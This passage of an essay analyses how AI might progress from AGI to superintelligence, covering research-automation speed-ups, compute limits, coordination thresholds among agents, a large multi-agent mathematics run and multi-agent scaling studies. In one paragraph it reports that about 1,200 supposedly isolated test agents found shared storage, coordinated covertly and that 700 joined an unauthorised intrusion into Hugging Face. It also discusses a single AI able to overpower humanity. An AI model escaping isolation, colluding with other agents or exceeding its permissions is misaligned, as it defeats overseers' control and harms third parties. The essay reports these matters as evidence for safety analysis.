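The steep rise also depends on several assumptions, most importantly that AI's work cannot make up for a shortage of human work. In formulas like Kwa's, it partly can. If 90% of the work speeds up 100-fold, the overall speed-up is 100^0.9, or about 63. At 99% it is 95, and at 100% it is 100. Most of the acceleration then comes early, and automating the last human steps adds little. The truth is probably between these two assumptions. More code can replace some careful thought about which experiment to run, for instance by making it easy to try them all, but somebody still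 has to decide what to investigate.

The speed-ups in the table also hold only if the human steps take no longer than before. The Next Web reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. If AI did 99% of the work but people needed five extra days to check it, the project would take seven days instead of two, and the speed-up would fall from 50 to 14.

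The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate. If AI did the last tenth of the work only twice as fast as people, full automation would make research about 17 times as fast instead of 100. If the human share of the work halves each year, from 20% to 10% to 5%, the speed-up rises from 4.8 to 9.2 to 16.8, slightly less than doubling each year. Research would accelerate suddenly only if AI took over the last tasks at nearly the same time.

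### Computing power, delays and harder ideas

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and thinking faster does not give them more chips. In Greenblatt's formula, if computing power is fixed, making labour 9, 50 or 100 times as fast makes progress only 3.4, 8.6 or 12.6 times as fast. The last tenth of automation still matters, but it speeds up labour by a factor of 11 (from 9 to 100) and progress by a factor of less than four.

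The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model, it can do so easily. The other version accounts for experiments on leading models needing more computing power as those models grow, and its results suggest that labour is of little use without more chips. The data cover too few companies to show which version is right.

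Kwa estimates that the supply of chips triples each year. In Greenblatt's formula, this makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year even if labour stays the same. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check this conclusion.

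Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. If a company needs a year to develop a model and two months of that is the final training run, speeding up everything else can make development at most six times as fast. Better algorithms or more chips could shorten the run, but having AI write the code faster would not be enough. New data centres and chip factories take even longer to build.

Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad cites an 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity between 1971 and 2014, reported by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could offset such a fall, because a company can copy AI researchers much faster than it can hire and train people. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, the number of copies a company can run would increase 18-fold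 in about 15 months.

Faster progress would also use up the easier ideas sooner. If AI software became harder to improve in the same way chips did, but research moved ten times as fast, the 18-fold fall would take about four years instead of 43. The supply of artificial researchers would still grow faster than the difficulty. But the copies would have to do different work because, as Epoch AI points out, making the same discovery twice is worth almost nothing. They would also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments.

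## Choosing what to study: one model, a group of models or the whole system

METR's estimate that the speed of progress had roughly doubled covered one company, and the tests of research ability covered single agents. Neither shows how fast AI as a whole is moving towards superintelligence, because that pace also depends on other laboratories, the supply of chips, the firms that use AI and the institutions that regulate it.

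A researcher can study a single model, an agent group (many copies or models that divide a task and exchange results), or the whole system of models, chips, laboratories, firms, institutions and people. This choice can affect whether the path to superintelligence looks like a threshold or a continuum. For example, if a company releases a model that is no more capable than its last one but a hundred times cheaper, the number of copies in use could soar, a change that a study of the single model would miss.

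| Question about one model | Question about the whole system |
|---|---|
| When does AI reach human level? | Which part limits the rate now, and what happens when that limit goes away? |
| Is this model AGI? | What can it do with memory, tools, permissions and many copies? |
| How should people prepare for AGI? | Which changes are likely, in what order, and how far apart? |

Suppose a laboratory's AI agents write 500 changes to its software each week, its staff can review 60, and its chips can test 40. The laboratory completes 40 changes a week, whether or not the model has reached human level. A better coding model would not raise that total, but 50% more chips would raise it to 60. To complete more than 60, the laboratory would need more reviewers as well as more chips.

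The same model can also perform very differently in different settings, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, compares a model to a genotype. Biologists plot how organisms with the same genes develop in different environments. Testers could similarly plot what one model does with and without external memory, with a search engine, with the ability to run code, and after several hours of unsupervised work. Permissions matter too. A model that could only recommend purchases can complete them once a company connects it to the payment system, even though the model has not changed.

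Genewein and colleagues suggest that the future may look more like a series of transformative changes than a single step caused by AGI. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI: larger models, new kinds of AI, large groups of agents and recursive self-improvement. AI developers could follow all four at once, so a government that prepared for one event might face several in quick succession.

### Cognitive industrialization

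Society could change greatly even if the best AI never improved again, because the cost of using it would keep falling. The table extends the earlier example of a job that needs $1 billion of computing today, comparing Genewein and colleagues' fourfold yearly fall in cost with a slower and a faster rate.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
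|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $250 million | $63 million | $16 million | $3.9 million | $980,000 |
| Fourfold | $63 million | $3.9 million | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| Tenfold | $10 million | $100,000 | $1,000 | $10 | 10 cents |

At the fourfold rate, a job that only governments and the largest companies can afford today would be affordable for a small firm in six years and for many individuals in ten. Genewein and colleagues imagine people paying a few dollars for AI work on the scale of the Navier–Stokes proof, or of a project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They expect such work to become a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers. They call this cognitive industrialization, by analogy with mechanical industrialization.

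If the cost fell smoothly, AI would become affordable to different customers at different times. At the fourfold rate, the billion-dollar job would be worth buying after about 5 years for someone who values it at $1 million, after 8.3 years at $10,000 and after 11.6 years at $100. Each group would see AI become affordable fairly quickly, but the groups would reach that point over several years.

The forecast could be wrong for several reasons. Newer models may need far more computing power, and competition may force people to use them. In cybersecurity, for example, both attackers and defenders have reason to use much more AI as it gets cheaper. Companies may use their additional computing power for AI research instead of serving customers. Some tasks will still need people, whose time would then become the expensive part of the job.

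The prices customers pay to reach a fixed test score have fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, according to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues, which is faster than the fourfold rate. Part of that fall came from price competition, which cannot continue indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues think some degree of cognitive industrialization is highly plausible even if the trends last only five more years. The cost would fall about a thousandfold in five years at the fourfold rate, or in ten years at the twofold rate.

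### A threshold in coordination

Cheap copies of an AI are of limited use if they cannot work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *Organizing Intelligence* that much of the economic change will come when AI agents become good at coordinating, which could bring back a threshold even if AI's skills improve smoothly.

In their model, people and AI agents form competing firms. Competence is skill at particular tasks, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in firms of every size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can become before output per worker starts to fall. Their illustrative formula for a firm with *m* workers is:

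output per worker = L × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

*L* is the firm's competence. The second factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the effect of coordination, which depends on *c*, the workers' average coordination ability. If *c* is below 1, output per worker is highest at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1. The table applies the formula to firms with a competence of 1.

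| Coordination (*c*) | Best number of workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 5.75 |
| 1.04 | no limit | 10 with a million workers |

When *c* reaches 1, the best firm size becomes unlimited. Above that point, larger firms are always more productive, so one giant AI firm could take over a large enough market. Imas and colleagues compare this to a phase transition. Firm size changes sharply at the threshold, but productivity changes gradually. Output per worker rises by less than 1% as *c* goes from 0.999 to 1. At a *c* of 1.04, a firm needs a million agents before each produces 10, while at a *c* of 1.5, a million agents would produce over 5,700 each. The effect on the economy would therefore depend on how far past the threshold AI went, which the model does not predict.

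Imas and colleagues give reasons why AI could cross the threshold. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand over work, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of a model share the same weights, can pass on their complete working state, and can pursue the same objective. But current groups of AI agents coordinate poorly, and Imas and colleagues say that whether AI will cross the threshold is an empirical question. They acknowledge that their formula is somewhat "ad hoc" and that their scenarios are not forecasts.

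In one example, human-level AI does not transform the economy because human teams remain far more productive. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is low if either skill is low, so each specialist working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that only matches the average person working alone has a competence of about 1.7.

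That AI still affects pay, though all fourteen people keep their jobs. Specialists' wages fall by 30%. Wages fall by 46% for coordinators, who are weak at both tasks but help others work together. Imas expects AI's impact to appear in wages before it appears in employment or market structure.

Jobs can disappear suddenly as AI improves. In one scenario, the AI scores 4 at both tasks and *c* rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists lose their jobs when *c* reaches about 0.85. By then, according to the formula, output per copy at the best firm size has risen only from 12.2 to about 13.8, but that is enough to undercut human teams, which also produce 13.8 per person and cannot accept lower pay. This happens well before the coordination threshold, when the best size for an AI firm is still only about eleven copies. In another scenario, people and AI work in the same firm, and specialist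 employment falls gradually to zero as the AI's skills improve.

The loss is sudden partly because all twelve specialists are equally productive in teams and have the same minimum wage. Real workers differ in both respects, so the same improvement in AI would probably displace them more gradually.

### The comparison with evolution

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect AGI to come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They base this on major transitions in evolution, from multicellular life to human culture, in which separate units joined into larger wholes. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, reports their claim that several models organised by software can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model.

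Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and that language let each generation build on what earlier ones knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. Evans and colleagues infer that the next great increase in intelligence will also be social, and will involve billions of people and even more AI agents.

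They also cite experiments in which reasoning models trained only to get correct answers began to produce internal debates between different points of view. These debates helped the models solve hard problems. The result supports the idea that discussion improves reasoning, but it is weak evidence against a single powerful AI because the debates took place inside one model.

Evolution does not clearly support a sharp threshold. In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, Rao (2026) discusses the origin of complex cells about two billion years ago. One ancestral cell formed a permanent partnership with a bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Cells also acquired a nucleus and more elaborate internal structures. Biologists still don't know the order of these changes. A long series of innovations can look like a single step after so much time, and Rao warns against treating these as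 one event.

The comparison is useful mainly as a reminder that a group can become more capable without better members. It doesn't show how fast this would happen with AI, and the examples are few and chosen with hindsight. Organisms also couldn't copy a trained brain or merge their memories, so their history is a poor guide to whether AI systems could combine into a single mind. Evans and colleagues call the idea of a single titanic mind "almost certainly wrong", but the evolutionary record doesn't support a claim that strong.

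### How fast organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the belief that existing institutions should stay as they are.

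Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics reply that the real obstacle is clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the obstacle but think the analysis should go on to ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. Making discovery another ten times as fast would save only about four months, while halving testing time would save three years. At that point, the rate of medical progress depends more on regulators and hospitals than on better AI.

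Imas and colleagues explain AI's small effect on the economy by its poor coordination, while Kapoor and colleagues point to slow-moving organisations. Comparing new companies with older ones is one way to test these explanations, because new companies have no old procedures to replace. If slow-moving organisations are the main obstacle, new companies built around AI should quickly outcompete older ones. If poor coordination is the main obstacle, it should hold back the new companies too. The comparison would work best in lightly regulated industries, since regulation can slow both kinds of company.

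Organisations may also change in ways that are hard to undo. The Huxiu essay describes firms that redesign their work around AI, stop training junior staff, let manual backups lapse and eventually cannot operate without AI. An AI that had never passed a test for AGI could have enormous effects in this way, without any laboratory announcing when the change happened.

Kapoor and colleagues' position allows for a fast move from AGI to ASI inside a laboratory, although they doubt that success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to open-ended research. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

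### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI's contract once made payments between them depend on AGI. According to Huxiu, the version of 28 October 2025 let OpenAI declare AGI only if an independent panel of experts confirmed it. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise lasted until 2030. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models and products already had a fixed end date of 2032 and covered models developed after AGI.

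Huxiu reports that the companies replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. The revenue share now runs until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, the revenue share no longer depended on whether he was right. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to seek a declaration of AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, and there was no generally accepted test to settle the dispute.

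The switch to fixed dates shows how awkward AGI is as a legal trigger, but it is not evidence about whether progress will jump. Two companies that both expected a sharp threshold could still want fixed dates, because a date is easier to verify. The disadvantage is that if AI transforms OpenAI's business in 2028, the payments will continue on the old schedule unless the companies renegotiate.

### One system that could act irreversibly

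Yudkowsky and Soares think the event that matters is the appearance of a single AI that could overpower humanity before anyone could stop it. After that point, people could not learn from a failure, so their safety methods would have to work the first time. On this view, it makes little difference how slowly hospitals or law firms adopt AI.

A system-wide view can easily hide a dangerous jump in one model's capability. Suppose researchers track the average capability of 1,000 AI models, each with a score of 50. In one week, a single model doubles its score to 100 and becomes able to do irreversible harm. The average rises by only 0.05 points, so the researchers would see almost no change.

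The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* applies a similar objection to theories about societies of agents. People need prices because knowledge is scattered among them, and contracts because they cannot directly verify one another's commitments. A unified AI could inspect all its parts and share resources among them, so it would need neither prices nor contracts. Economics and the study of institutions might then be poor guides to its behaviour.

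Work by Imas and colleagues gives this objection some support. Shared weights, a shared working state and a common objective would help copies coordinate, but would also make a group behave more like one system. If AI went far past the coordination threshold, the difference between a society of agents and the single AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear might not matter much.

Imas and colleagues recount an incident that shows why researchers need to study groups of models as well as single ones. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing one isolated copy could not have revealed this behaviour.

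Anyone who studies the whole system should therefore keep a separate record of the most dangerous model or agent group, including the irreversible actions it could take and the permissions it would need. Yudkowsky and Soares' objection applies even without a sudden jump in capability, because the consequences would be just as irreversible if an AI acquired such an ability through long, smooth improvement.

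### When the wider view becomes too vague to test

A theory that includes chips, firms, laws and people can explain almost any outcome. Its supporters can blame slow progress on some limit and explain faster progress by saying the limit has gone. The theory would be too vague to test if they named the limit only after seeing the result, or added another part to the system each time a forecast failed.

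Evans and colleagues come close to this when they write that the intelligence explosion "is already here" in reasoning models, work that people and AI do together, and groups of agents. They give no measure of the explosion and describe no observation that would count against their claim.

A testable claim has to name the limit, the size of the expected change and the result that would prove it wrong. In the earlier laboratory example, a researcher might say that chips are the limit, and that 50% more of them will raise completed changes from 40 a week to about 60 within three months if the staff and models stay the same. If the weekly total is still below 45 by then, something else was holding the laboratory back.

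Imas's forecast about wages nearly meets this standard. It would be wrong if employment fell first in the occupations most exposed to AI while pay held steady, though Imas would need to specify the occupations and the period. Kapoor and colleagues would need to estimate how fast organisations can change before anyone could check whether that speed is the limiting factor.

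## Measuring speed, copies and parallel work

Three quantities determine how much copies of one model can do together. Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through a chain of dependent steps. The number of copies is the available computing power divided by what one copy needs. Parallel efficiency is the gain in results from each added copy. It is the hardest of the three to predict because it depends on the task, and in some experiments adding copies made the results worse.

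### Serial speed and price

Researchers usually give serial speed in tokens per second. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a study of a language model that learned to work in teams, assumes that an agent reads 15,000 tokens per second and writes 50. Fifty tokens is roughly 37 words, so the agent writes about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. But it may need far more words than a person to reach the same answer, so time per finished task is a better measure.

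That time varies with how busy the servers are. To remove this effect, Zarov and colleagues replay the log of each run. They advance each agent's clock at the two fixed rates, add the time its tools actually took, and use the latest clock reading as the time for the whole group.

Serial speed sets a minimum time that extra copies cannot reduce. If a problem needs a chain of 10 million tokens, each of which depends on the ones before, a model writing 50 tokens per second takes about 56 hours, whether one copy is running or a million.

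The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, or $50 per million tokens. At that price, a copy that writes 50 tokens per second costs $9 an hour, or about $79,000 for a year of nonstop writing. Reading text and using tools would cost extra. The company that owns the model probably pays less than the public price.

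### How many copies a stock of chips can run

The number of copies follows from a short formula:

copies = (chips × useful operations per chip per second) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second)

As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. The model in *Avalon-M1* uses 12 billion of its 120 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 24 billion operations per token, or 1.2 trillion per second at 50 tokens per second. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a tenth of them do useful work, it can run about 83 copies at that speed, and 100,000 such chips can run about 8.3 million. The same chips could run about 830,000 copies of a model that used ten times as many parameters per token.

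These are rough upper estimates, since each copy also takes up memory and has to read text as well as write it. A separate estimate, based on prices, is that $1 billion would pay for about 12,700 copies of Astra, a leading model, to run continuously for a year at $79,000 each.

There is also a tradeoff between speed and the number of copies, because both depend on the same chips. A chip produces the most tokens in total when it serves many copies at once, but each copy then runs more slowly. A forecast can't be right if it assumes both the highest possible speed and the largest possible number of copies.

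### Twenty-five-fold or tenfold growth

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI copies the world can run grows 25-fold each year. The tenfold estimate by Genewein and colleagues is for effective compute. The table starts from 100,000 copies and adds a slower case with fivefold growth each year, which is half the 25-fold rate on a logarithmic scale.

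| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 500,000 | 2.5 million | 12.5 million | 313 million |
| Tenfold | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 25-fold | 2.5 million | 62.5 million | 1.6 billion | 977 billion |

The two published annual growth rates differ by a factor of 2.5, so projections based on them differ by a factor of nearly 100 after five years. But even fivefold growth a year would multiply the number of copies by a million in under nine years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* newsletter similarly argues that even if the rate of improvement halved, AI could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technology and then grow another millionfold within a decade.

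The forum essay *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* splits the 25-fold figure into two factors. The cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen tenfold a year since 2022, and the hardware that runs models has grown 2.5-fold a year. The lower overall estimate, tenfold, also includes a factor of 2.5, for investment, but its factors for cheaper computing and better algorithms multiply to only 4.5, compared with the essay's tenfold fall in cost. Rounding accounts for the rest of the gap between the two estimates.

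The factor of 10 is higher partly because it tracks the cost of running models over a few years, and prices can fall through competition as well as better technology. The algorithmic factor in the tenfold estimate comes mainly from a decade of data on the computation needed to train models. The 25-fold figure may also count cheaper chips twice. If the 2.5 refers to computing power rather than money, both it and the fall in running costs include the effect of cheaper chips. Removing the overlap would leave growth of about 17-fold.

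The 25-fold estimate is more relevant because it concerns running models of a fixed ability. The tenfold estimate is based on a longer record and is safer for a forecast of several years. Neither gives the number of copies of the newest model that can run, since that model may need far more computing power than its predecessor.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest public example of parallel work by AI is OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer.

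OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches as the speed grows. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so at that point the equations no longer describe a real fluid. The proof establishes statements C and D of the official problem.

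On 1 September, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the Clay Institute's open prize problems and some easier problems. Its researchers had heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups looked for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and others looked for a case where smoothness breaks down.

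One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a version with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

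The successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

| Measure | Total | Per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years | 88 hours |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 13 million, or 41 per second |
| Messages | 2.7 million | 270, or about 3 an hour |
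| Cost at Astra's public price | $6.5 million | $650 |

The per-agent figures assume that all 10,000 agents ran throughout and did all the work on the problem. The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is probably too high for this group because OpenAI moved agents across partway through. The cost is a rough estimate because the internal model has no public price, but it is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

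### The dispute over credit

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. It contacted the two mathematicians on 6 September, after checking its own proof, and learned that they had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they reached that result first, and points out that its own Euler result has no outside force and that the proofs differ significantly.

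OpenAI also says it is unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Axios raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished discoveries.

The dispute also affects how much we can learn from the run about parallel work. If the agents had received a decisive idea from outside, the 880,000 agent-hours would measure the time taken to complete a proof rather than find one. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was useful because it suggested that some famous problems were within reach.

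### The run beside the bar for superintelligence

Even 10,000 of the experts in the definition of ASI, each working 2,000 hours a year, would put in 200 million hours over their ten years. The Navier–Stokes run used less than half a percent of that. At the same size, the group would have needed about 2.3 years to match it.

But nobody knows how many hours of expert work one agent-hour equals. An agent writes much faster than a person and does not sleep, but it may spend an hour waiting for a program to finish or repeating what another copy has already tried. The run would equal about 4,400 years of expert work if one agent-hour equaled ten expert-hours, but about 44 years if it equaled a tenth of one. The ratio also differs between tasks, so a figure from mathematics would not apply to running a hospital.

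Comparing results is better. The agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, which suggests that they may have met the standard for ASI on this one problem. The definition requires meeting that standard on virtually all tasks, including those where no computer can check the answer.

### What happens when researchers add agents

OpenAI did not repeat the run with fewer agents, so the run can't be used to measure parallel efficiency. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of agents. The Microsoft researchers asked groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild five large pieces of software from scratch in six hours without internet access. The agents had no manager and chose their own tasks. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished software passed.

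| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per added agent, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | – |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 0.24 |
| 128 | 28.8% | 0.02 |

Each agent after the 32nd added about a tenth as much as the ones before. On the document converter pandoc, the researchers tested up to 1,024 agents. The score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024, so the last 896 agents together added about 4 points. The remaining tests may have been harder, which would make the added agents look less efficient than they were.

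Extra agents also saved time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while 8 agents took until the 90-minute check. Using 16 times as many agents therefore made the work about three times as fast.

*Avalon-M1* shows where larger groups do worse. A chief agent could hire up to two, four or eight specialists, all copies of the same model.

| Test | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
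|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (mathematical proofs) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard tasks (software repair) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

Every increase in group size helped with professional work, which divides easily, but in software repair eight specialists did worse than one agent alone. In long projects, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

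Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from teamwork or only from more computation. A single agent made to write as many tokens as the group of eight achieved about four fifths of the group's gain. Eight agents that never communicated, with a ninth copy choosing the best answer, scored within a point of the group on average. The group's main advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent writing the same number of tokens, for example 48 minutes per proof instead of 132.

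The reason is the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. All of a single agent's tokens are on this path, but in most tests only 26% to 50% of the group's tokens were. By that measure alone, dividing the work could make it two to four times as fast, which fits the threefold gain.

In *Avalon-M1*, the amount of code grew with the number of specialists to the power of 0.41, so doubling the specialists produced only 1.3 times as much code. This exponent corresponds to λ in the standard model of research growth and is well below the illustrative value of 0.7. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the exponent is low partly because the count leaves out the chief agent. Counted this way, the exponent would have been about 0.73 even if output had risen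 in proportion to the whole group.

### When the total budget stays the same

In those experiments, adding agents usually meant using more computing power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) held total computing power constant, so each extra agent left less for the others. It compared single agents with four kinds of group, using three model families and 260 configurations in all.

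The best result was an 81% improvement over a single agent, achieved on financial analysis by a group with a central coordinator. On a planning task, where each step limits the next, all four kinds of group did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. Groups tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Errors multiplied 17-fold in groups whose members worked separately, and about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work.

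The 45% figure does not always hold. In *Avalon-M1*, eight specialists raised the score on graduate-level science questions from 85% to 88%, but lowered the score on software repair, where a single agent scored only 27.5%. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best kind of group for 87% of configurations not used to fit it.

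How agents are organised can matter as much as how many there are. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for the right to take the next step, and the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents whose steps lead to success earn money and produce slightly altered successors, while bankrupt agents disappear. On a mathematics test, a population of deliberately limited agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0%, while a single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9%.

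However, 57.0% was the best run, and the average was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. The trading agents did better at cutting data-transfer costs, reaching an average cost of 673, compared with 999 for a group that simply made repeated attempts.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which gains level off or reverse as groups grow. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams beat single agents but cost substantially more to run. Genewein and colleagues list Toby Ord's essay *Swarm scaling* (2026) among studies of how larger groups trade speed against total cost, and how that tradeoff depends on whether the task can be split.

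### Whether enough human-level copies make a superintelligence

The argument in favour is that a research institute can solve problems that no single member could, and Genewein and colleagues think groups of AGIs could do the same by dividing the work among specialists. Agents already divide some work this way without being told to. In *Agensh*, all the agents received the same prompt, but in the group of 128 they began to choose reviewers by experience, and in the group of 1,024 several specialised in merging other agents' work.

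Running many copies also helps with search. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in a thousand chance of success and a computer can recognise a correct answer. The middle column of the table shows the chance that at least one copy succeeds if their attempts are independent. In the last column, 40% of problems need an idea the model cannot produce, so every copy fails on them.

| Copies | Independent attempts | Shared blind spot on 40% of problems |
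|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 38% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 60% |

Human experts differ in education and experience, but copies of a model start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. If they share a blind spot, going from 10,000 copies to a million will not remove it. This is the main objection to relying on numbers alone. Different instructions can make copies behave differently, as in *Economy of Minds*, but communication can undo this. *AgentFugue* (2026) warns that agents that keep reading the same notes may settle on one approach too early. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from specialisation.

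Tasks that must be done in order are another obstacle. A million copies cannot shorten a chain of dependent steps. Faster copies would speed up the thinking, but they would still have to wait a month for the results of a month-long experiment.

How capable each copy is also matters. AGI only has to match the median person, and 10,000 median people would not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours or even in ten years. OpenAI's agents were far better at mathematics than the median person, so the run is evidence about large groups of expert-level copies, not large groups of AGIs. The first AGI will probably be superhuman at many tasks, which narrows the gap between AGIs and expert-level copies, but a group would still be weak at any task that all its members are weak at.

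On present evidence, enough copies could probably outperform large groups of experts on work that can be split into parts and has checkable answers. They probably could not do so on virtually all tasks unless the individual models were better or more varied. If so, AI would pass the standard for ASI in different fields at different times as the number of copies grew.

### Mistakes in counting copies

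The most common mistake is to treat copies as independent minds. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. With copies that all make the same errors, the vote is right only 60% of the time, and their unanimity makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

Another mistake is to compare a group of agents with a single agent that had far less computing power. A fair test gives the single agent the same number of tokens, as *Avalon-M1* did, or compares the group with separate attempts and a method for choosing among them.

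Forecasters can also count the same computing power twice. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes a fixed budget that can be used to make one agent stronger or to run more agents. If effective compute grows tenfold, a company can run ten times as many copies of its current model, or the same number of copies of a model that needs ten times as much compute. Doing both would require a hundredfold increase.

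## Measuring memory, bandwidth and shared learning

Two minds that reason equally well can differ in how much they hold in mind at once, how much they remember over time, how fast they take in and produce information, and whether one can pass what it learns to the other. The table compares people with a language model like the one in *Avalon-M1*, which has 120 billion parameters, reads 15,000 tokens per second and writes 50 per second. Most of the figures are rough.

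| Variable | Unit | AI | Human | Test of usable capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Tokens or items held at once | A million tokens advertised by leading models | About 4 items | How many changing values the subject can track |
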